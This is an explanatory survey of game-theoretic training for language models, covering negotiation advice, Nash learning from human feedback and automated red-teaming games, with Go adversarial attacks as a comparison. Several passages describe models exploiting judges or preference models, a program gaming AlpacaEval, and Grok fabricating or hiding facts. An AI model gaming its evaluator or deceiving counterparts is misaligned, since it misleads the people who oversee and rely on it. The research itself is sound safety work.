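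The rest of the conversation then fits the definition of a sequential game. The model's wording counts as a chance event, because the same instruction can produce different messages. A player's information state contains the messages so far, the player's own past instructions and any private information, such as how much they value each kind of fruit. When the conversation ends, another language model reads it and assigns the payoffs. OpenSpiel's CFR solver computes how often to use each instruction at each point, and a program adds the chosen instruction to the model's prompt.

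A simplified example shows what the solver does. Suppose two agents are trading fruit and each receives one instruction, to be assertive or calm. If both are assertive, the deal falls through:

| | Assertive | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| **Assertive** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Calm** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If the other agent is assertive with probability $p$, being assertive earns $4(1-p)$ on average and being calm earns $p + 3(1-p)$. The two payoffs are equal when $p = 1/2$. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same policy, a program would therefore have each agent be assertive half the time. Both would average 2, less than the 3 they would get by always staying calm, because a quarter of their deals would fail.

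Gemp and colleagues tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 models on 200 randomly generated games of each type. The baseline was the same model given the uninformative instruction "any".

| Conversation | What the solver chooses | Gain over the baseline | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | appeal to logic, character or emotion | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | day to propose | 0.037 | 0.010 |
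| Trading fruit | tone | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The gain is what a player earns by adopting the solver's policy while the other player keeps the baseline. The NashConv figures are for when both players follow the solver. In games with mixed interests, CFR guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the low NashConv is a useful check that it came close to a Nash equilibrium here.

Debates are scored 0 or 1, and on that scale a gain of 0.106 would mean about one more win in every ten debates. But Gemp and colleagues calculated these gains within the games they built, using payoffs from a language model. They did not test whether the advice helps in negotiations with people.

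They also trained a small neural network to imitate the solver, so it could give advice in new games without solving them. They let players choose between the network's advice and the baseline. At the approximate equilibrium, players chose the network 76% of the time for trading fruit but only 44% of the time for scheduling meetings. The researchers suspect that the network's summary of the conversation captured its tone but little about which day would suit both sides.

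### Who chooses the payoffs?

The main objection to this approach is that the modeller chooses both the payoffs and the available instructions, and a real agent's goals may not match them. Suppose a failed deal in the fruit example also damages a business relationship, so that its true payoff is −2 for each side instead of 0. The equilibrium probability of being assertive then falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If both agents still follow the original advice, they average 1.5, while an agent that switched to always being calm would get 2. The original advice therefore has a NashConv of 1 in the game the agents are actually playing, even though its NashConv is zero in the solver's table.

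A missing instruction causes the same problem. If a tone that isn't on the list would earn 2.5 against the solver's mixture, the solver can't select it, and NashConv over the listed instructions is still zero.

Gemp and colleagues address the second problem with PSRO. For fruit trading, they started with the tones "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and "submissive" had the highest probability at equilibrium. The program then tried random new tones against the equilibrium mixture and kept the best. Over three rounds, it added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". The researchers concede that a finite number of rounds cannot cover everything a person could say.

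For payoffs, they argue that a written description of the goal is more flexible than a fixed formula, and that a language model can apply it accurately enough. They checked this on thousands of short exchanges with known payoffs, and the larger PaLM 2 model's errors were often below 10%. But these exchanges followed fixed templates, so they were easier to score than a free conversation. The researchers also made up the players' preferences, so the test doesn't show whether a description would capture what a real user wants.

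They also acknowledge that their models assume the players have the same payoffs and action spaces, and they consider it debatable whether language models are faithful enough to support conclusions about real interactions. They warn that individually rational agents can leave a group worse off, and suggest looking for equilibria with high total welfare, which would require knowing every player's payoffs.

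The same objection applies to MixTalk, where the researchers set the value of each fact, the cost of checking it and the penalty for being caught lying. Mahmud and colleagues varied the payoffs and used three settings (used cars, job applications and insurance claims), and the rankings differed little between settings. Changing the rules on evidence had a larger effect. When claims were free and nobody could check them, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, Grok mostly left out unfavourable facts. How a model behaves in one version of the game is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under other rules.

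### Strategies written as programs

In ordinary PSRO, reinforcement learning trains each new policy as a neural network, which is hard for people to read. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes the policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the code of the current opponents or a summary of how they play. The PSRO loop ran for 20 rounds.

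The researchers compared three ways of writing a program. The model could write it in one attempt, revise it up to ten times if it was losing, or use AlphaEvolve to improve many versions in parallel.

The first game was repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match. The test opponents were 43 bots that people had written for programming competitions, ranging from one that always plays rock to the competition winners.

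| Method | Average score against the bots | Loss to the most difficult bot |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written in one attempt | 130 | 67 |
| Programs with revisions | 160 | 38 |
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 |
| Gemma 3 language model choosing every throw | 193 | 67 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 165 | 16 |

The programs did much better than PSRO with neural networks, but contextual regret minimisation, an existing learning method, beat them on both measures. Gemma 3 had a higher average but needed 1,000 model calls per match, whereas a finished program needs none.

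One of the best programs combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw and gave much more weight to those that had worked recently. It also estimated how the opponent would predict the program's play. Its average score of 238 would have placed it between second and third in the competition.

Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included material on rock-paper-scissors strategies, but they argue that the model still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents in each round. Their results nevertheless suggest that prior knowledge helped a lot. Without any information about its opponents, the model wrote programs that averaged 135 against the bots. However, these programs were not robust, since they lost to the most difficult bot by 614.

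The second game was Leduc poker, with 100 hands per match. There were only three test opponents: a near-equilibrium policy computed by an improved form of CFR, a bot that always calls, and a bot that folds whenever it can. AlphaEvolve's programs averaged 49.3 per match, compared with 39.8 for the near-equilibrium policy and 13.3 for PSRO with neural networks. Their advantage over the near-equilibrium policy came entirely from matches against the bot that always calls, where they won 110 and the near-equilibrium policy won 62. They won less than the near-equilibrium policy did against the bot that folds.

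AlphaEvolve's programs lost only 4.4 per match to the near-equilibrium policy, which Hennes and colleagues interpret as a sign of robustness. This is weak evidence, because in rock-paper-scissors a player who always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium policy.

The best poker program shows why readable code is useful. It estimates how likely the opponent is to fold, then weighs the pot it would win from a fold against what it would win or lose after a call. If the pot is 4 chips, the opponent folds 30% of the time and a called raise loses 3 chips on average, then raising loses an average of 0.9 chips (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9). Against an opponent who always folds, a raise wins the pot with any cards, so the program bluffs constantly. A reader can find this rule in the code, but would have to infer a neural network's rule from its play. Hennes and colleagues did not test how well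 other people could understand or predict the programs.

These experiments don't show whether the method could handle a game like Stratego, where the position and the opponents' strategies might not fit in a prompt. They also avoid the problem of working out what an agent's goals should be, because the rules of poker and rock-paper-scissors fix the payoffs.

In a later project, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used language models to write search algorithms that work in many games. They developed the general search code separately from the advice for each game so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of good advice for that of a good search method. They used 50 OpenSpiel games for training and more than 400 environments for testing. In games with hidden information, automatic checks rejected code that accessed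 what the opponent was hiding.

Li and colleagues used alpha-Rank and a voting-based rating to compare algorithms written by language models with 15 established tree-search methods. Their most consistent algorithm ranked first in all four groups of tests. The language models did not play the games, so these rankings measure the algorithms they wrote.

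## Did the equilibrium methods carry over to training on human preferences?

Most of the work in the last section used language models that others had already trained. Researchers at DeepMind, including some who had worked on DeepNash, have also used game theory to train language models.

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in line with these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind Game Arena's ratings, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Direct preference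 optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model but makes the same assumption.

### When no score fits

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No set of scores can fit this cycle, just as no Elo ratings can fit rock-paper-scissors. If raters see all three pairs equally often, all three answers get the same score.

Most raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even if no rater is inconsistent. Suppose 20% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, another 20% rank them C, A, B, and the rest choose at random. The first and third groups prefer A to B, and so do half of the random choosers, which makes 60%. In the same way, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with three raters.

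The scores also depend on which pairs the raters see. If nobody compares A with C, the Bradley–Terry model infers the result from the other two pairs. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so the model multiplies them and predicts that 69% of raters will prefer A to C, but only 40% do.

A small change in opinion can also have a large effect. If the share of raters who prefer A to B rises from 60% to 62%, A gets the highest score. A model that only maximised the score would always answer A, even though 60% of raters prefer C to A.

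Munos and colleagues show that maximising scores can favour a strategy raters prefer less often, even when the scores fit the raters' preferences perfectly. In their example, a model can either give a middling answer every time or give an excellent answer a third of the time and a poor one otherwise. The second strategy has the higher average score (0.73 against 0.69), but raters prefer the middling answer in 50 comparisons out of 99.

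### A game between two copies of the model

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads both answers and estimates the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Two copies of the language model answer the same prompt, and each copy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The target is its equilibrium policy:

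$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

No other policy can win more than half of the comparisons against this one. In the 60% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the 62% version, it gives A and B about 31% of the time each and C 37.5% of the time, so a small change in opinion causes only a small change in behaviour.

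The target is much older than language models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that it matches maximal lotteries, a voting rule from 1965. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference game to a 2015 paper by Miroslav Dudík and others on learning from comparisons.

### The Nash-MD update

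Munos and colleagues call their algorithm Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a general optimisation method. Let $\mu$ be the model before this stage of training, $\pi_t$ the current policy, $\eta$ the step size and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\mu$. Each update has two steps.

1. **Build an opponent by pulling the current policy slightly back towards the starting model:**

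$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

2. **Shift probability towards the answers that do well against this opponent:**

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mu}(y)\, e^{\eta\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t^{\mu})}.$$

Suppose the current model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the starting model gave all three equally often, $\eta$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1. The opponent then gives A 57% of the time and B and C 21% each. In the 60% cycle, A wins 50% of comparisons against this opponent, B wins 46% and C wins 54%. The new policy gives A 57% of the time, B 21% and C 22%. C gains the most because it beats A, which the model was overusing.

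Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After $T$ updates, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. Convergence of the latest policy matters more here than in poker, because averaging over all past policies would mean storing many copies of a large language model. But the proof applies to policies stored as tables of probabilities, not to neural networks. With the settings from the paper's experiments ($\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps), the bound would be about 12.5, which guarantees very little.

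### How close is Nash-MD to R-NaD?

With the penalty included, one copy's payoff for answering $y$ when the other answers $y'$ is

$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} + \tau \log\frac{\pi'(y')}{\mu(y')}.$$

This has the same form as the transformed reward in R-NaD, DeepNash's training algorithm. The two methods differ in what they do with it:

| | R-NaD | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
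| Original payoff | result of the game | probability that a person prefers the answer |
| Penalty | log-ratio to a reference policy, paid to the opponent | the same |
| Reference policy | replaced after every round | always the starting model |
| Opponent | current policy | mixture of the current policy and the reference |
| Learning rule | replicator dynamics | mirror descent |
| Where it converges in theory | equilibrium of the original game | equilibrium of the game with the penalty |

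The fixed reference would be a drawback in Stratego, because it leaves the final policy exploitable, but it can be an advantage for a language model. Munos and colleagues point out that the preference model may be accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and that developers may want the new model to stay close to one they know to be safe.

Nash-MD is closer to magnetic mirror descent, which also has a fixed reference. If Nash-MD used the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture, the two updates would differ only in how they define the step size.

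The DeepNash and NLHF projects shared people and mathematics, but there is no evidence that Nash-MD was adapted from R-NaD. Rémi Munos, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot are authors of both papers. The NLHF paper presents Nash-MD as a new variant of mirror descent and mentions R-NaD only in a list of other methods whose latest policy converges. The clearest documented link is in the convergence proof, which uses a lemma from a 2020 paper on hidden-information games that Munos wrote with several people who later built DeepNash, including Julien Perolat and Karl Tuyls.

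### The summarisation experiments

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model of the same size on 92,820 human comparisons. On new comparisons, the preference model agreed with the human raters about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%.

The practical version of Nash-MD takes one gradient step at a time instead of calculating each update exactly. It writes the opponent's summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, mixing the predictions of the current and starting models. A setting $\beta$ controls the starting model's share in the mixture. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, which compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match:

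| Starting model's share ($\beta$) | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response to the starting model) | 14.8% |

The best version won 59.8% of comparisons with RLHF, a figure cited in the overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). But the win rate falls to 51.9% at the next setting before rising again, a drop larger than the margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. Differences between training runs probably explain some of this, so the top figure probably overstates the advantage. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, partly because the comparison also depends on the quality of the reward and preference models.

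### Later methods

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, mostly due to sampling from the mixture. Their own method, Nash Prox, penalises distance from the starting model and, to steady the learning, from a slowly moving average of the model's own weights. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and had a larger Gemma model judge the answers. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the model learns, and 56.3% with online IPO, a simpler method that also aims for the equilibrium.

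On real text, online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons. It had failed to converge in an artificial game with preferences that no score could fit, as expected, since it isn't designed to find the equilibrium. Its better result on text suggests that cycles in preferences did not matter much there.

Tiapkin and colleagues also describe COMAL, a 2024 method that keeps replacing its reference policy, as R-NaD does. They trace this idea to the proximal point method, an optimisation technique from 1970.

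The best-known practical method is Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), also from 2024. In theory, each round makes an answer more likely if it tends to beat the current model's answers. In practice, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a stronger model adds one, and a judge rates them all. DNO keeps pairs of answers with a large difference in rating and trains the model on them with DPO. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers and the score corrects for length. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, higher than the 70B version's.

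These gains are weak evidence that the game theory helps. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the practical method is a form of repeated DPO and does not inherit the convergence guarantees. It also benefits from the answers of the stronger model, GPT-4o, since leaving them out lowered the score by at least 6 points. GPT-4o also judged the results, and each result comes from a single run.

Theorists are still working on what these methods can guarantee. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), Nan, Li and colleagues show that the standard approach may explore too few answers, and that the resulting losses can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. Their proposed version explores deliberately and avoids this growth. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the preference game to image generators.

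### A released model

The clearest documented use in a released model is Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that it trained the model partly with self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO). Two of the method's creators, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and Matthieu Geist, had worked on NLHF before moving to Cohere.

In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (SRPO), Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained one policy to write answers and another to improve them. The improver tries to write a revision that people prefer to the original, and the writer tries to write answers that leave little room for improvement. The researchers turned this contest into an ordinary supervised learning problem because they considered game-solving methods hard to scale. On a set of difficult prompts, SRPO beat DPO and IPO by 4 percentage points without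 any revision and by 6 after one revision.

However, SRPO doesn't compute the same equilibrium as NLHF, because the improver sees the writer's answer before it replies. The writer therefore gains nothing by being unpredictable. In the 60% cycle, the improver can always find a reply that 60% of raters prefer to the writer's answer.

Cohere compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and one other method for training Command A to follow instructions. SRPO did best across Cohere's evaluations, so Cohere used it for the final version of the Instruct model, an early stage of Command A. Later stages used other algorithms and a Bradley–Terry reward model. A commercial developer has therefore used a relative of NLHF for part of its training, but this is not evidence that Nash-MD or R-NaD is in use.

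### Does the equilibrium reflect good values?

An equilibrium among raters' preferences can still reflect bad values. If there are only two possible answers, and 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong one to a correct one, the equilibrium is to give the wrong answer every time, and RLHF would also favour that answer.

Defenders of NLHF make the narrower claim that it combines people's preferences better than RLHF does. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. RLHF works like the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, so red beats blue by 7 points to 6. NLHF's equilibrium is blue, which a majority prefers to either alternative. If green weren't an option, RLHF would also pick blue, so adding a colour that nobody ranks first changes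 its answer.

Yet red may be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, and the two people who rank blue last may dislike it intensely. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average satisfaction a method can lose because of this. In its model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and is more likely to pick the better of two answers when the difference is large. A parameter, also called $\beta$, controls how reliably users pick the better one. At $\beta = 10$, a user who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the better one 73% of the time.

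In the worst case, NLHF achieves about $2/\beta$ of the highest possible average satisfaction, or a fifth at $\beta = 10$. No method can guarantee more if each user makes only one comparison. For large $\beta$, RLHF achieves at most half that fraction in its worst case, and when the model must stay near its starting point, the fraction can shrink exponentially as $\beta$ grows. This is a good argument for NLHF over RLHF, although a guarantee of one fifth is weak.

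Munos and colleagues also suggest that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences. That holds for their example, in which the preferences form a cycle. Without a cycle, the equilibrium can be as one-sided as RLHF. If 51% of raters prefer A to B, the equilibrium without a penalty is to answer A every time. With a penalty of the strength used in the summarisation experiments, a model that started out neutral would answer A 78% of the time.

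### Are the gains worth the trouble?

The measured advantage over simpler methods is small. Nash Prox only narrowly beat online DPO, and Tsai and colleagues mention that another Llama model trained with SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, had scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval. INPO, which does aim for the equilibrium, had reached 42.6%. The three AlpacaEval results don't show which method is best, because the starting models and test conditions differed.

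One reply is that average win rates are the wrong test, because an equilibrium policy protects against the worst-case opponent. Its advantage over a score-based method should be largest when preferences form cycles, so a benchmark with few cycles would not reveal it. But by the same reasoning, the extra work is worthwhile only if cycles are common in real feedback. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disagreed about whether individuals have cyclic preferences, although groups can have them even if individuals don't.

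### Gaming the preference model

A language model can also learn to give answers that the preference model scores highly rather than answers that people prefer. Munos and colleagues hoped that comparing answers directly could avoid some of the faults of reward models, but they suspected this "preference hacking" in one of their own results. The policy trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8% of comparisons with the RLHF policy, and they suggest that it had overfitted to that one opponent.

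The paper's other figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the policy learned its own task badly. A policy that had hacked the preference model should score well on that model. This one was trained to maximise its score against the starting model, yet it scored 93.3%, while the best Nash-MD version scored 98.6%. It may have had little left to learn from once it was beating a weak, fixed opponent almost every time.

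Language models that act as judges are easy to fool. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same specially crafted reply to every prompt. They also cite evidence that a judge favours models trained on data it generated.

The penalty for leaving the starting model offers some protection, because it discourages strange answers outside the preference model's training data. Munos and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the preference model with people, but someone must be available for every comparison during training. The equilibrium calculation itself offers no protection, because if the preference model ranks one misleading answer above all others, the equilibrium is to always give that answer.

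## Have they been used in red teaming, debate and other safety research?

Developers use red teaming to find unknown faults in language models. They look for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train the model to handle them. People can do this by hand, but a second language model can write far more test prompts. Red teaming then becomes a game between an attacker and a defender, which researchers have tried to solve with PSRO and with self-play.

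### Red teaming with PSRO

An attacker that trains against an unchanging defender tends to find a type of prompt that works and repeat it. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker that wrote 54.7% of its prompts about stealing and 23.1% about killing. A developer who fixed the defender's answers to those prompts would have learned little about its other weaknesses.

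Their alternative, the Red Teaming Game, is a conversation of three exchanges. The first prompt comes from a human-written set, and the attacking model writes the next two. A separate network scores how harmful each reply is, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. CFR would have to search the whole vocabulary at every step of every sentence, so the researchers used PSRO instead. Each policy is a complete language model, and new policies are trained with PPO. The attackers also get a bonus for variety.

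All the models were small, with 3 billion parameters. Over 15 rounds, NashConv (which the paper calls exploitability) fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. The human-written opening prompts drew a harmful reply from the first defender 52% of the time and from the last defender 1% of the time. In the later exchanges, the last attacker still succeeded about 10% of the time against the last defender. It succeeded about 70% of the time against the untrained defender, up from 40% for the first attacker.

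The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender separately, each against a fixed opponent, and then matched them with models from the populations. A positive score means that the replies were harmful on average:

| Attacker | Defender | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | The fixed defender it trained against | +10.02 |
| Trained alone | From the PSRO population | −6.90 |
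| The fixed attacker | Trained alone against it | −9.65 |
| From the PSRO population | Trained alone | +7.43 |

Both models trained alone did very well against the opponent they knew and badly against a new one. This is the best evidence in the paper for using a population. The absolute figures are less reliable, because the network that scored the final models had also supplied their rewards during training. Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a game made of sentences, so the true NashConv could be higher than 0.8. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attackers surpass human red teamers, but they compared the attackers with a fixed list of human-written prompts, whereas a person in a real conversation could adapt to the replies.

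### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Later projects mostly train one attacker and one defender instead of two populations. In Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model plays both sides. They justify this setup with a short theorem. A judge network scores each reply from −1 to 1, where a negative score means harmful, and the theorem assumes that a refusal scores 0. The defender can get 0 by refusing everything, so it must average at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium. If any prompt gave the defender a negative expected score, the attacker could bring the average below 0 by always using that prompt, so no such prompt exists at equilibrium.

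A defender can have a positive expected score and still give harmful replies. If 95% of its replies to a prompt score 0.1 and the rest score −1, its average is 0.045. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring the defender to play a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. A harmful reply then has zero probability, because refusing would score higher.

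These theorems describe what training would produce if it reached an exact equilibrium, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing one is generally intractable for large language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, compared with about $10^{66}$ starting positions in Stratego. Training tries a tiny fraction of these prompts and finds only approximate best responses. It can therefore make the defender safe only against attackers that training can find, and only by the standards of a judge that may overlook some kinds of harm.

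### Attacks from outside the game

Self-play seems to help. Liu and colleagues compared it with training a defender on a fixed set of attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-14B model gave harmful replies to 74% of the prompts. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities. Self-play also produced more varied attackers. No single tactic made up more than 30% of their attacks, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time.

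Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, compare several of these methods on attacks that were not part of training. The figures are success rates against Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated attackers that send a single prompt at a time, while X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns:

| Defender | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
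| Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 66.9% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 25.3% | 54.7% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 17.8% | 42.8% | 79.1% |

DACE's own attacker succeeded only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time against the defender from the same stage of training. The X-Teaming figure is so high partly because it counts a request as successful if any of ten attempts works. But 37.5% of individual attempts succeeded, so the defender is much less safe than its results in the training game suggest. That game contained only single prompts, and the defender's skill carried over only partly to longer conversations.

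Yu and colleagues describe two ways this kind of training can go wrong. The attacker can settle on a few tricks, and the defender can forget how to handle old attacks once the attacker moves on. The first problem is hard to detect from the game's results alone, because the attacker's success rate can fall either when the defender improves or when the attacker gets worse. They tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. It succeeded 44% of the time after 150 training steps but only 14% after 300, compared with 33% for an untrained attacker.

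To address the first problem, DACE divides attacks into 120 types and rewards the attacker for using the rarer ones. Late in training, its attacker covered 88% of the types, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, and succeeded 68% of the time against the four unfamiliar models. To prevent forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and keeps testing the defender on those that still seem dangerous. PSRO keeps its old policies for much the same reason, but DACE stores individual prompts instead of whole attackers.

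### Should the game be zero-sum?

Ma and colleagues gave the two sides opposite payoffs, as did Liu and colleagues for the main part of their game. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy. A defender should answer harmless questions helpfully and refuse harmful ones. An attacker that earns the opposite of the defender's reward can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real threats.

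In their system, AdvGame, the attacker instead has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. It scores when the defender complies with a harmful request or turns down a harmless one. The two sides are separate models, and a judge compares pairs of replies instead of giving each a score. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 8.5%. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

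| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No running average of the weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

An attacker that keeps improving makes this a game, but it mattered less than the other two parts. It made almost no difference on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. The largest effect came from generating the training examples with a running average of each model's weights, which steadied the learning. Paulus and colleagues, including Rémi Munos, took this averaging from the work on Nash learning from human feedback. Munos worked on that project and on DeepNash. DeepMind's game theory research therefore contributed to AdvGame, but mainly through a way of stabilising training.

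When the judge scored replies one at a time, both models' scores improved during training, but the finished defender was less safe. The models had apparently learned to exploit the judge.

AdvGame penalises the attacker for straying from ordinary language, so its defender trains only on attacks that people can read. On HarmBench, the success rate of PAIR, which also writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which adds strings of meaningless characters, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% with Self-RedTeam. The Llama version of AdvGame also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 69.9% compared with 98.8% for the original model.

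Other groups kept using opposed payoffs in 2026. *CHASE* alternates between training an attacker and a defender, neither of which has access to the other's internals. *AgentSafeEvo* extends the game to agents that use tools over several steps. Its defender earns rewards for being both safe and useful, and its attacker earns the negative of the defender's average reward. Paulus and colleagues' objection seems to apply here too, since an attacker could earn a high reward by making the agent useless without making it dangerous.

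### Go programs as a test case

When adversarial training fails on language models, it is hard to tell whether the method is at fault or the models make many mistakes anyway. The cause is somewhat easier to identify in Go, because the rules fix the payoffs, an opponent can attack only by making legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The adversaries won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when it searched enough to be superhuman, but they lost to amateurs. Their best-known strategy lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and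 captures the ring. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this strategy, and human experts have used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo was therefore highly exploitable even though it won nearly all of its ordinary games. Self-play had not exposed the weakness, presumably because both copies misjudged rings in the same way and neither exploited them.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table shows the share of games the defended program lost, with the number of search steps it made per move in brackets. KataGo needs no more than 64 steps per move to be superhuman.

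| Defence | Original adversary | Adversaries trained later |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to KataGo's training | 0% | 91% (512) to a new type of attack; 56% (65,536) to a new ring attack on a later version |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | a few percent | 81% (512) and 42% (65,536) to two different ring attacks |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

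All three defences worked against the original adversary but failed against new ones. The new attacks also took little computation. In one case, the researchers retrained an adversary that no longer won any games, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. Most of the new attacks still relied on a ring, with differences in shape that hardly matter to a human player. The programs had learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

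The second defence is similar to the loops used for language models. In each round, the researchers trained an adversary against the current program, then trained the program against that adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The program learned to beat every earlier adversary, but it still lost to the ninth, which had used about a quarter as much computation, and to another trained separately. The training increased the computation needed for an attack. The separate adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps, but 4% when it used 4,096.

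Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover the ring attack without help and train agents to resist it. PSRO would choose its mixture of opponents more carefully than their loop did, but it would still need to train a new attacker in every round, which in their experiment took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that PSRO and league training, another population method, made Street Fighter agents somewhat harder to exploit. People could still beat the agents fairly consistently with a simple defensive strategy.

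A better network might also help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers so that the program could process more of the board at once. On 24 games from the original ring attack, this reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But these games were fixed, and nearly every defence Tseng and colleagues tried had also worked against a fixed attack. Training a new adversary against this network would be a harder test.

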